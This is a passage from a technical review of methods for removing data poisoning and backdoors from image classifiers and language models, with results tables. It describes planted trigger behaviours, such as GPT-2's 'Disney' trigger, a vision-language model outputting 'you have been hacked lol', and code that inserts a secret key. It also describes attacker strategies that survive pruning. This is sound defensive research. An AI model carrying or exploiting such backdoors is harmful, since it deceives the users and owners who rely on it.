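The owner can also ignore the forget set and continue training on the retain set. If the poison was a small part of the data, the best parameters for the retain set may be close to the current ones, and a little more training might reach them. This is much safer than gradient ascent because every step lowers the loss on good data, but it may leave the attack in place.

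Pawelczyk and colleagues tested both ideas and several combinations of them:

| Method | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Continue training on the retain set |
| Noisy gradient descent | Do the same, adding random noise to each step |
| Gradient ascent | Raise the loss on the forget set |
| NegGrad+ | Lower the loss on the retain set and raise it on the forget set at the same time |
| SCRUB | Train a copy of the model to agree with the original on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set |
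| CFk | Continue training only the last k layers on the retain set |
| EUk | Reset the last k layers and train them from scratch on the retain set |

The eighth method was Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks parameters instead of training them.

The researchers made the task easier in one respect by giving every method the complete forget set, which contained all the poisoned examples and no clean ones. Each method could use up to 10% of the compute used for the original training. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. In most tests, between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data was poisoned.

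None of the eight methods matched retraining in both removing the poison and preserving accuracy across the attacks. Continued training did best against the attack that lowers overall accuracy. With 750 poisoned images among the 50,000, the results for ResNet-18 were:

| Repair | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.67% |
| Retraining from scratch | 89.24% |
| Gradient descent | 87.71% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% |
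| CFk, last three layers | 71.20% |
| EUk, last three layers | 49.90% |
| Gradient ascent, NegGrad+, noisy gradient descent | 10% |

Random guessing among ten classes would give an accuracy of 10%. Gradient descent recovered about 80% of the accuracy lost to the attack, measured against retraining. With 1,250 poisoned images, it raised accuracy from 69.62% to 86.69%, recovering 87% of the loss. It needed most of its ten passes to do so. After two passes, accuracy in the 750-image test was only 83.67%.

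Pawelczyk and colleagues write that SCRUB failed completely against this attack, but by their figures it regained about half of the lost accuracy. They also let the attacker alter the 750 images without limit, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic.

Retraining the last layers made the damage worse, probably because the poison had also changed the earlier layers, so the new last layers were trained on distorted features.

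Continued training did much less against the targeted attack. It preserved ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary images but typically left the targeted test images misclassified. Gradient ascent removed some of the attack's effect but lowered accuracy by well over ten points. This evidence is limited because the attack worked on only about 29 of the 100 test images the researchers targeted.

For GPT-2, the researchers planted a backdoor triggered by the word "Disney", using up to 355 training reviews that contained it. No method removed this backdoor either. Gradient ascent weakened the targeted attack on ResNet-18 but brought no similar improvement on GPT-2. Resetting the last three layers left GPT-2 unable to write its answer as text, and its accuracy fell to zero.

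### The Gaussian-noise test

A repair may stop an attack's visible effects without removing everything the model learned from the poison. To detect what remains, Pawelczyk and colleagues used the harmless noise poison mentioned at the start. The test has four steps:

1. Add a different pattern of random noise to each of a few hundred training images, keep their correct labels and save every pattern.
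2. Train the model on the altered data, then apply the repair.
3. For each original image without its noise, compute how the repaired model's loss would change with each pixel. This is a gradient with respect to the image, not the parameters.
4. Compare that gradient with the saved noise.

The comparison is a dot product, scaled so that chance results have a known distribution:

score = (g · ξ) / (ε × length of g)

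where g is the gradient, ξ the noise pattern and ε the standard deviation of the noise. If the model is independent of the noise, the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A mean away from zero reveals that the noise is still affecting the model.

In one run with 750 poisoned images, the mean score was 0.346 away from zero before the repair and 0.234 away after noisy gradient descent. The remaining effect is more than six times what chance would typically produce, since the average of 750 independent chance scores would typically be about 0.037 away from zero.

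The researchers also measured what share of the noise patterns in the training data a tester could identify while mistaking 1% of fresh patterns for training data. A perfect repair would lower that share to 1% as well.

| Repair of ResNet-18, 750 noisy images | Detection rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | not applicable |
| Gradient descent | 2.8% | 90.2% |
| CFk | 2.7% | 90.2% |
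| EUk | 2.6% | 88.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 2.4% | 85.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.8% | 62.1% |
| Noisy gradient descent | 1.5% | 87.3% |

Retraining reached 89.9% accuracy. Continued training matched that accuracy but removed none of the measurable trace of the poisoned data. Noisy gradient descent came closest to a full repair here, but it lowered GPT-2's accuracy by roughly ten points.

Most of the methods had looked successful in a standard membership inference test. In that test, the tester guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it is below some threshold. A good classifier also has a low loss on images it has never seen, so the loss barely separates the two groups. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the standard test hardly detected the noisy images even before the repair, so failing to detect them afterwards was very weak evidence that the repair had worked. The noise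 test is more sensitive because the tester knows all 3,072 numbers in each pattern and can search for it. More powerful membership tests exist, but they usually require training hundreds of extra models.

The noise test uses noise that never made the model misbehave, so a trace of it does not prove harm. The test also works only with noise that the tester planted and saved, so an owner cannot use it to look for an unknown attacker's poison. It can still show that a repair method leaves traces in general.

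### Why the repairs fall short

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poisoned examples move the parameters much further than the same number of random clean examples would, so undoing their effect takes more steps than a small compute budget allows. The second is that poisoned examples move the parameters in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so more training on clean data cannot move the parameters back.

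The second explanation extends the earlier point about a nonsense phrase that no clean document contains. In a linear model, the gradient for each weight is the prediction error multiplied by the matching input. If an input is 0 whenever the trigger is absent, its weight has a gradient of exactly zero on every clean example. To change that weight with gradient updates, the owner has to use examples that contain the trigger.

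The experiments behind both explanations used simple models. To test the first, the researchers trained logistic regression on features from a ResNet-18, with and without the poison, and added up the differences between the parameters. Removing poison changed the parameters far more than removing random clean images did. To test the second, they used linear regression and found that the direction needed to undo the poison was almost at right angles to the direction of further training on clean data. Both kinds of model have a single best solution, which makes these distances and directions easy to measure. A deep network has many equally good solutions and can change its features, so the experiments do not establish that either explanation holds for deep networks.

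The second explanation also fits some of the results better than others. It would explain why continued training failed against the targeted attack and the noise. But continued training regained most of the accuracy lost to the accuracy-lowering attack, so clean data must have corrected much of that damage.

Abdelraheem and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent worked well on CLIP because large pretrained models store a backdoor and ordinary skills in largely separate directions, so ascent can remove the backdoor without much damage to the skills. The kind of attack probably matters too. Their poisoned examples had a trigger and a wrong label, and ascent pushes the model away from that label, while the targeted and noisy images in the earlier study had correct labels.

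*MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods whose tests include ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, supports this second reason. When given the full list of poisoned examples, most of its methods neutralised simple backdoors and kept accuracy high, but five did not, and the results depended on the type of attack. So model size cannot be the whole explanation. Correct labels cannot be the whole explanation either, because the "Disney" backdoor in GPT-2 survived even though it had a trigger and wrong labels.

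### Retraining the MLP layers of a language model

*Position* (2026), an essay on what unlearning means for language models, treats poisoning as an especially hard test of unlearning because the attacker plants a behaviour rather than a passage to memorise. A model that no longer reproduces the poisoned text may still respond to the trigger.

One way to remove the behaviour is to replace the layers that contain most of it. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. Attention combines information from different words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each word's representation separately. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion parameters, on data containing several similar triggers, such as "James Bond"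 and "Jim Bar". They compared the fine-tuned model's parameters with those of a clean model and found the largest differences in the MLPs and in the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers.

They then reset selected parts to their values from before fine-tuning and trained those parts for ten passes on the same dataset without the poison:

| Parts reset and retrained | Share of parameters | Attack success rate |
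|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 90.29% |
| Embedding layer | 12.26% | 86.61% |
| MLPs in layers 7–27 | 49.35% | 49.25% |
| MLPs in layers 0–20 | 49.35% | 34.46% |
| All MLPs | 65.80% | 26.81% |
| All MLPs and the embedding layer | 78.06% | 22.97% |
| Whole model | 100% | 22.56% |

The models misclassified about 20% of inputs even without a trigger, so a rate near 20% with the trigger means the backdoor is almost gone. Retraining all the MLPs achieved 94% of the reduction that retraining the whole model did.

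The parameters had to be reset, because training that started from the poisoned values did not repair the model, even with clean data. This agrees with what Pawelczyk and colleagues found for continued training. The choice of layers also mattered, because the early MLPs contributed more to the backdoor than the late ones. This may partly explain why methods that retrain only the last few layers do badly.

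This repair has little advantage over repeating the fine-tuning. The owner needs the original base model, the cleaned dataset and as many passes as the poisoned training took. With those, the owner could fine-tune the whole model again, which is exact unlearning. Training only the MLPs updates a third fewer parameters, but leaves the attention weights as the poisoned data shaped them. Sivapiromrat and colleagues also used a clean model to locate the affected layers, which the owner would not normally have.

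### Training the model to ignore the trigger

Gradient ascent has another weakness in classifiers. Lowering the probability of the attacker's label raises the probabilities of the other labels, so the trigger may then cause a different wrong answer. The attack success rate doesn't detect this change, which Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) call trigger shifting in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*.

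Their method, TICU, trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. It first uses a clustering program to find likely poisoned texts and works out the trigger from words, phrases or sentence structures they share. It then makes a copy of each clean text, inserts the trigger and trains the model on the pair with this loss:

loss = error on clean texts + 1.0 × difference in predictions + 0.1 × difference in internal representations + 0.05 × squared distance from the poisoned model's parameters

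The two middle terms give the model examples, missing from ordinary clean data, in which the trigger appears but doesn't change the answer. The last term keeps the parameters from moving too far. Without it, the trigger made the model assign the attacker's label to 40.93% of texts in one test, up from 9.33% with it.

Chapagain and colleagues tested five language models, with between 66 million and about 7 billion parameters, on three text-classification tasks and three attacks, for 45 combinations in all. They inserted the trigger into the test texts, kept the correct labels, and measured how close accuracy came to that of a model trained only on clean data. TICU came closer than any rival method in 30 of the 45 combinations.

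TICU's most impressive result was for Llama 2 on film reviews, with an unusual sentence structure as the trigger. TICU came within 0.36 points of the clean model, while the best rival was 12.10 points away. But the rival's gap varied greatly across three runs, and the rival assigned the attacker's label to only 5.96% of the texts, against 19.96% for TICU. For the same attack on Mistral 7B with news articles, TICU reached an accuracy of 46.80%, compared with the clean model's 78.50%, and the trigger still produced the attacker's label 69.07% of the time.

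TICU depends on finding the right trigger, and the researchers did not separately measure how often the clustering program succeeded. Some backdoors also respond to more than one trigger. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained a model with only "James Bond" as the trigger, "James" alone produced the attacker's label about 43% of the time. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a search for alternative triggers in image classifiers. After the classifiers were fine-tuned on correctly labelled images containing such triggers, the attack success rate remained above 95% for three kinds of attack on CIFAR-10. Chapagain and colleagues say that TICU gives no guarantee for triggers it was not trained on.

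The language-model repairs also used far more compute than the 10% limit that Pawelczyk and colleagues set. TICU used ten passes to repair models that had trained on poisoned data for five, and each pass processed every text with and without the trigger. Fine-tuning again on clean data would have taken less compute. Both repairs also dealt with visible triggers and wrong labels in classification tasks, so they do not contradict the earlier finding about subtle, correctly labelled poison. Thota and Nilizadeh studied summarization, where gradient ascent recovered 85.3% of the original behaviour. None of these experiments tried to remove poison from a large pretraining run, where avoiding full retraining would save the most compute.

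## Pruning or weakening the affected parts of the network

Clean examples have little effect on weights that respond only to a trigger, which is one reason further training on clean data can leave a backdoor in place. But if a few parts of the network produce the poisoned behaviour and contribute little to ordinary predictions, the owner can remove or weaken them without losing much performance on clean inputs. Finding those parts is difficult. Some methods need only clean data, while others need examples of the poison or at least the trigger.

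### Removing neurons that stay inactive on clean data

Each neuron in a network multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes on the total. In many image classifiers, the neuron outputs zero if the total is negative, so it can be active for some inputs and dormant for others.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, confirmed earlier evidence that triggers activate neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. Their repair removes such neurons:

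1. Run trusted clean inputs through the network and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, the final layer that looks for local patterns in the input.
2. Remove these neurons one after another, starting with the least active, and measure clean accuracy each time.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, 4% in their tests.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

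The owner doesn't need poisoned examples or knowledge of the trigger. The researchers tested the method on a face recogniser triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a recogniser of spoken digits triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector triggered by a sticky note. Pruning alone, without step 4, lowered the attack success rate to 0%, 13% and 35% respectively. The rate fell sharply only after they had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, but clean accuracy had hardly changed by then. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't observe this drop, so they keep pruning until clean accuracy falls.

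An attacker who controls the training can defeat pruning by making the backdoor use the same neurons as ordinary predictions. To demonstrate this, Liu and colleagues trained a network on clean data, removed its dormant neurons and trained the smaller network on poisoned data. They then put the removed neurons back as decoys, with lower biases to keep them dormant. An owner who prunes the least active neurons removes the decoys first and leaves the backdoor intact. In the face recogniser, the attack kept working until pruning had reduced clean accuracy below 23%.

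Someone who can only plant training examples cannot carry out those steps. But a backdoor learned from poisoned data might also use active neurons, for instance by suppressing them or making them respond unusually strongly.

Fine-tuning helps with shared neurons because clean inputs activate them, so training on clean data changes their weights. It does much less for dormant neurons, which pruning removes. Liu and colleagues therefore combined the two:

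| Backdoor | No repair | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, in active neurons | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, in active neurons | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, in active neurons | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The figures are attack success rates. Those for traffic signs are higher partly because any wrong answer counted as a success, while the other two attacks had to produce a particular wrong answer. Fine-Pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and the fine-tuning took only a few minutes. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the method is guaranteed to work. An attacker who supplies the trained network might find weights that contain the backdoor and that fine-tuning barely changes.

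### Finding neurons that are sensitive to small changes

A backdoor neuron may be inactive on clean inputs but close to activating. Suppose a clean image contributes 3.0 to a neuron's total and the bias is −3.2, so the total is −0.2 and the neuron outputs zero. Increasing the weights by 10% and moving the bias 10% closer to zero gives 3.3 − 2.88 = 0.42, and the neuron now activates on an image that contains no trigger.

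Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, used this sensitivity to find the neurons to remove. They changed every neuron's weights and bias by up to a fixed percentage, choosing the changes that most increased the loss on clean images. Changes of the same size caused more errors in backdoored networks than in a clean one, and in most of these errors the network predicted the attacker's label.

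Their repair gives each neuron a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. All masks start at 1. The program repeatedly finds the most damaging changes to the neurons and then adjusts the masks to lower this total:

α × clean loss + (1 − α) × clean loss under the most damaging changes

A higher α puts more weight on ordinary accuracy and less on resistance to the changes. When the masks have settled, the program removes the neurons whose masks are below a threshold. The method needs little data because it learns only one mask per neuron, and ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons compared with 11 million parameters.

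Wu and Wang used 500 clean images and no poisoned ones to repair ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows results averaged over six backdoor attacks, which had a mean success rate of 97.6% before repair.

| Repair | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 12.4% | 3.53 |
| Fine-tuning with twice the learning rate | 3.0% | 7.04 |
| Fine-Pruning | 21.3% | 2.00 |
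| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.2% | 1.47 |

Fine-Pruning's average covers large differences between attacks. An attack that blends the trigger into the whole image still worked 65.4% of the time after Fine-Pruning, compared with 0.5% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Two of the six attacks used correctly labelled poison, which gradient ascent handles badly. Adversarial Neuron Pruning cut their success rates to 4.0% and 0.3%. It doesn't train on the poison, so the poison's labels can't affect the repair. These rates were measured straight after the repair, so they don't show whether the behaviour would return if the models were later exposed to poisoned data again.

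Being dormant or sensitive is only indirect evidence that a neuron belongs to a backdoor. An owner who had the trigger could measure how much each neuron's output changes when the trigger is added to the same inputs, which researchers call the trigger-activated change. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) argue that Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning and similar methods often choose neurons for which this change is small. These methods may therefore remove useful neurons and miss some that the attack needs.

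Iwahana and colleagues propose an alternative that estimates the trigger's effect from clean images. It uses the list of numbers that the network produces just before its final layer turns them into class scores. For each class, the method calculates the smallest single shift to this list that would make the network assign every clean image to that class. The attacker's class usually needs a smaller shift than the others, because training on the backdoor has moved that class's boundary closer to the clean images. The owner then fine-tunes the network to classify images correctly even when this smaller shift is applied. They report that this removed backdoors more reliably than existing methods on three image datasets. The method removes no neurons, but it depends on identifying the attacker's class correctly.

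### Selective Synaptic Dampening

An owner who has found some of the poisoned data can look for parameters that are unusually important to it. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) measures each parameter's importance with Fisher information, the average squared gradient over a set of examples. A high value means that a small change to the parameter would greatly change the model's predictions on those examples.

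The method calculates one importance for the forget set, F_f, and another for the whole training set, F_D. It changes a parameter only if:

F_f > α × F_D

It then multiplies the parameter by:

β = λ × F_D / F_f, or by 1 if this is smaller

The setting α determines how specialised a parameter must be before the method changes it, and λ determines how strongly the method shrinks it. With α = 10 and λ = 5, three parameters that all start at 2.0 would change as follows:

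| What the parameter responds to | F_f | F_D | F_f / F_D | Multiply by | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost only the trigger | 40 | 0.4 | 100 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The trigger and some ordinary images | 10 | 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mostly ordinary images | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 |

Setting every selected parameter to zero would treat the first two alike, although the second also helps with ordinary images. An owner could protect the second by raising α, but this would also spare other parameters that the attack relies on. Shrinking each parameter in proportion to its specialisation avoids having to choose between zeroing it and leaving it unchanged.

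The owner needs the forget set and one pass over the training data to calculate F_D. After that, only F_D has to be stored, and it takes about as much space as a checkpoint because it contains one number per parameter. The training data may still contain undiscovered poison during this pass, but F_D is an average, so poison that makes up only 1% or 2% of the examples usually has little effect on it.

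### Why dampening can beat retraining

In tests by Goel and colleagues, dampening could remove a backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified, but it sometimes severely reduced accuracy on clean images. *Potion*, by the three researchers who developed dampening, changes the method in two ways to reduce this loss.

The first is a measure of importance based on the gradient of the length of the model's output vector instead of the gradient of the loss, so it doesn't depend on the labels. The researchers found that this produced fewer extreme values, which made the method less likely to select a useful parameter by mistake.

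They also changed how the method chooses α. The search starts with a high value and lowers it step by step, so that each attempt changes more of the model. After each attempt, the method measures how often the model still gives the known poisoned images the attacker's label. The search stops when this share has fallen to 20% of its original value. Aiming for zero would damage the model, because some of the poisoned images actually belong to the class the attacker chose (about one in ten in CIFAR-10).

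Accuracy on the remaining training data would be a misleading measure of the repair, because that data still contains undiscovered poisoned images. When the repair works, the model stops giving those images their false labels, which looks like a loss of accuracy.

The main tests used the white-pixel backdoor from the Goel benchmark. The researchers poisoned 100, 500 or 1,000 images (0.2%, 1% or 2%) in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and gave each repair method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images. The scores below are accuracy on test images with the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any of the poison.

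| Repair | Average over 10% to 100% of poison known | All poison known | One poisoned image known | Average change in clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.24% | 18.24% | 18.24% | 0 |
| Retraining without the known poison | 40.68% | 99.99% | 19.49% | +0.04 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 83.41% | 85.89% | 18.24% | −5.68 |
| Potion | 93.72% | 94.50% | 68.01% | −1.41 |

The changes in clean accuracy correspond to the first column of scores. *Potion* describes that column as the share of poison removed, but an unrepaired model already scores 18.24%. Relative to that baseline, Potion repaired about 92% of the damage, ordinary dampening 80% and retraining 27%.

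Retraining does worse on average because the new model learns the backdoor again from the poisoned images the owner missed. Dampening never trains on those images. All the poisoned images contain the same trigger and probably rely on many of the same parameters, so weakening the parameters that matter to the known ones also weakens the model's response to the rest. Retraining gives the better result once the owner has found all the poisoned images.

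For pruning to work, the poisoned examples must have something in common. Examples with swapped labels, such as a cat labelled as a dog, need not share a trigger. The network may memorise each mistake separately, in which case removing one would do little about the others.

More complex triggers also made the repair less reliable. On a larger image classifier trained on ImageNet, Potion scored 68.0% when the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole image, compared with 65.1% for retraining and 43.9% for no repair. It scored 96.9% when the trigger appeared in a random corner, but no method could remove that backdoor when given only one poisoned example.

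In the timed tests on CIFAR-10, Potion took 11 seconds and retraining took 141. For a model this small, Potion's ability to work with an incomplete forget set is more useful than the two minutes it saves.

### Removing directions from vision-language models

Pruning methods designed for image classifiers may not transfer to larger models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on models that answer questions about images and caption them. Such a model has an image encoder, a language model and an adapter that connects the two. The attacks in the main tests poisoned the data used to fine-tune the adapter, so that the model output the phrase "you have been hacked lol" when an image contained a trigger.

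The table gives the range of attack success rates over six attacks and two tasks for each model.

| Repair | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6–100% | 95.7–100% |
| Fine-Pruning | 0–97.9% | 0–99.8% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 0.2–99.0% | 94.9–100% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% |

Adversarial Neuron Pruning reached its lowest rate only by damaging the model, whose score for answering questions about clean images fell from 66.4 to 18.0. Yang and colleagues had to adapt both pruning methods to these models, so other adaptations might do better.

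OrthoPurify removes directions instead of neurons. A direction combines many numbers in the network in fixed proportions. If the backdoor is spread over neurons that ordinary predictions also depend on, deleting any one of them removes only part of the backdoor and makes those predictions worse. Removing a direction changes all of those neurons slightly and leaves everything at right angles to that direction unchanged.

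OrthoPurify has four steps:

1. Subtract the published pretrained weights from the suspect weights, which gives the change made by fine-tuning.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model for eight steps on 64 clean examples, and calculate its change in the same way.
3. Find the ten main directions of each change in every weight matrix, and compare the two sets. A direction in the suspect model that lies more than 50° from the clean set probably belongs to the backdoor.
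4. Subtract the part of the suspect change that lies along those directions.

The owner doesn't need poisoned examples or knowledge of the trigger. A few steps of fine-tuning on clean data are enough because the main directions appear very early. The backdoor directions found after two steps had a similarity above 0.97 to those found with a fully trained clean model, where 1 means identical.

Clean performance usually stayed about the same or improved. The largest drop in question answering was from 70.2 to 61.4, for one attack on LLaVA. Yang and colleagues also found that OrthoPurify did little harm to models without a backdoor, so an owner could use it as a precaution.

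Removing the directions that OrthoPurify targets breaks the attack, but those directions don't contain the whole backdoor. When Yang and colleagues kept only those directions and discarded the rest of the fine-tuning, the attack rarely worked. The attack apparently also needs what the model learned for its ordinary task.

An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoor to stay closer to the clean directions. In a test of this strategy, lowering the threshold from 50° to 20° still reduced the attack success rate to zero. When the attacker's constraint was stricter, the model no longer learned the backdoor properly. But the test covered one attack on one model, and the defender had already lowered the threshold in response.

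### Weight orthogonalisation in language models

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) proposes a related repair for language models called NEEDLE. It needs neither the poisoned training data nor a clean copy of the model, but the owner must know the trigger. The owner adds the trigger to ordinary prompts and compares the model's internal activity with and without it. At each layer, NEEDLE takes the average difference and removes the part that overlaps with the average activity on ordinary prompts. The remainder is the backdoor direction for that layer.

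The repair then uses weight orthogonalisation, which edits the weights so that the layer's output has no component along this direction. This requires no further training, but a simple version makes the model less safe because the backdoor direction overlaps with directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, removing the backdoor direction alone increased the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points.

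NEEDLE therefore estimates four refusal directions from examples of refused and answered harmful requests, and keeps the layer's output along them unchanged. If b is the backdoor direction and u is the part of b at right angles to the refusal directions, the edit to a weight matrix W is:

new W = W − u(bᵀW) / (length of u)²

For example, suppose a layer with two outputs produces (4, 2), refusal uses the direction (1, 0), and the backdoor uses (0.6, 0.8). The output along the backdoor direction is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. Subtracting four times that direction leaves (1.6, −1.2), which removes the backdoor but also reduces the refusal part from 4 to 1.6. NEEDLE changes only the second number, giving (4, −3). The output along the backdoor direction is then 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, and the refusal part is still 4.

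NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. Each edit changes what later layers receive, so NEEDLE also fits a small correction at every layer to restore the refusal part. In one test, editing all the layers removed the backdoor completely but lowered general ability by about 4%, compared with 0.2% for editing only layers 12 to 34.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned two models of about 4 billion parameters on data with two kinds of trigger. The planted behaviours were an insult, a refusal to help, and the insertion of a secret key into code. The results average all six combinations:

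| Model and repair | Attack success rate | Relative loss of general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, no repair | 99.5% | not applicable |
| Gemma 3, clean fine-tuning | 69.3% | −0.8% (a gain) |
| Gemma 3, NEEDLE | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3, no repair | 99.1% | not applicable |
| Qwen3, clean fine-tuning | 65.4% | −2.0% (a gain) |
| Qwen3, NEEDLE | 5.0% | 0.7% |

The share of harmful responses rose by an average of 4.0 points on Gemma. On Qwen it fell by 3.7 points, mostly because of a 28.5-point fall in one of the six cases.

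NEEDLE removed the code attack completely. It did worst when the planted behaviour was itself a refusal, an attack that still worked up to 15.5% of the time on Qwen. In that case, the backdoor and refusal directions overlap so much that the method can remove little without also weakening refusal. Fine-tuning on prompts containing the trigger, paired with ordinary answers, lowered this attack's success rate to 0.5% but made the model more likely to answer harmful requests.

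Both direction-based methods have been tested mainly on backdoors planted during fine-tuning. OrthoPurify could not remove a backdoor that was already in the published pretrained weights, because it edits only what fine-tuning added to those weights. NEEDLE doesn't need the pretrained weights, so an owner could try it on a backdoor from pretraining. However, Kim and colleagues planted all of their backdoors by fine-tuning models that had already been trained as assistants.

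## Adversarial training against poisoned data

Pruning removes the parts of a network that an attack relies on. Adversarial training keeps the whole network and trains it on deliberately misleading inputs until they no longer change its answers. The owner doesn't have to find the poisoned examples first, but does have to decide what kind of alteration to prepare for. Researchers use the name for several different procedures:

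| Procedure | What the training program alters | Purpose | Clean data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Each input separately | Protects the finished model against altered inputs | An ordinary training set |
| The same procedure on poisoned data | Each input separately | Prevents small alterations to the training data from lowering accuracy | None |
| Training against simulated poison | Some inputs in each batch, so as to attack the others | Prevents targeted attacks and some backdoors | None |
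| Trigger search | All inputs, with one shared pattern | Repairs a finished model | A small set |

### Standard adversarial training

The original purpose of adversarial training has nothing to do with poisoned data. An attacker who cannot reach the training set may still alter the inputs that a finished model receives, for instance by changing the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Madry and colleagues published the standard defence, which Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, write as:

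min over θ of the average of [ max over Δ in S of L(θ, x + Δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x an input, y its correct label and L the loss. S is the set of alterations the owner wants the model to withstand, such as changing each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. For each input, an inner search looks for the alteration Δ in S that raises the loss the most. The program then takes an ordinary training step on the altered input with its correct label.

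The inner search usually works by gradient steps too. The program computes how the loss would change with each pixel, moves the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and moves any pixel that has passed the limit back within it. With ten inner steps, every batch needs ten gradient computations for the search and one for the parameters, so training takes about 11 times as much computation. The retraining run that took Goel and colleagues 50 minutes would take a little over nine hours.

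Adversarial training also makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021), adversarial training with pixel changes of up to 8 brightness levels lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.62% to 85.18%. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides errors on altered inputs into the model's ordinary mistakes and the correct answers that a permitted alteration can overturn. Training that reduces the second kind of error can increase the first, and the paper's method, TRADES, lets the owner choose how to balance them.

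### Small alterations to the training data

Tao and colleagues used the same procedure against attackers who try to lower a model's overall accuracy by slightly altering training images while keeping the correct labels. These attackers can alter every image in the dataset, and then retraining without the poisoned examples is impossible because no data would remain.

Tao and colleagues prove that adversarial training limits the damage. If the attacker changed each image by at most ε and the inner search uses the same limit, then for any classifier:

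average loss on the original images ≤ average worst-case loss on the altered images

If the attacker moved an image by at most ε, the original is within ε of the altered version, so it falls in the range that the inner search covers. The worst image in that range must have at least as high a loss as the original. Lowering the worst-case loss on the poisoned data therefore lowers an upper limit on the loss on clean data.

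They use a simple classification problem to show how this changes what a model learns. Suppose each example has one strong feature, with an average value of 1 for the first class and −1 for the second, and thousands of weak features that average 0.01 and −0.01. An attacker who can change each value by 0.02 can reverse all the weak features. A model trained on the result learns to associate them with the wrong classes and fails on clean data. In adversarial training with the same limit, the inner search can reverse the weak features again, so they stop being useful. The search can only reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0.98, so the model learns to rely on the strong feature.

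The researchers then altered every training image in CIFAR-10 in several ways and measured accuracy on clean test images:

| Alteration to the training images | Standard training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| Changes that make each image resemble another class | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| Changes that make each image easier to classify | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
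| The same random pattern on all images of a class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

In the last row, the standard model did no better than guessing. It had apparently learned the faint patterns instead of the objects in the photographs. Adding random noise of the same maximum size during training helped little, so the search for the most damaging alteration matters.

The bound no longer holds if the attacker makes larger changes than the owner allows for, or changes the labels. It also concerns average loss on clean data, which changes little under a backdoor or an attack on a single chosen photograph. The result therefore supports the earlier description of adversarial training as a strong defence against untargeted poisoning, but gives no such assurance against targeted attacks or backdoors.

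Choosing which alterations to allow can be difficult even without a deliberate attack. Tao and colleagues trained models on images made by placing a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half was enough to identify the class. Models given standard training used only the digit. In earlier work by other researchers, models adversarially trained with moderate changes to every pixel still scored about 50% when the digits were random, no better than guessing between two classes. Tao and colleagues instead allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph, which raised accuracy to between 88.6% and 91.2%. This required knowing which half of the image was misleading.

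### Why it can make backdoors worse

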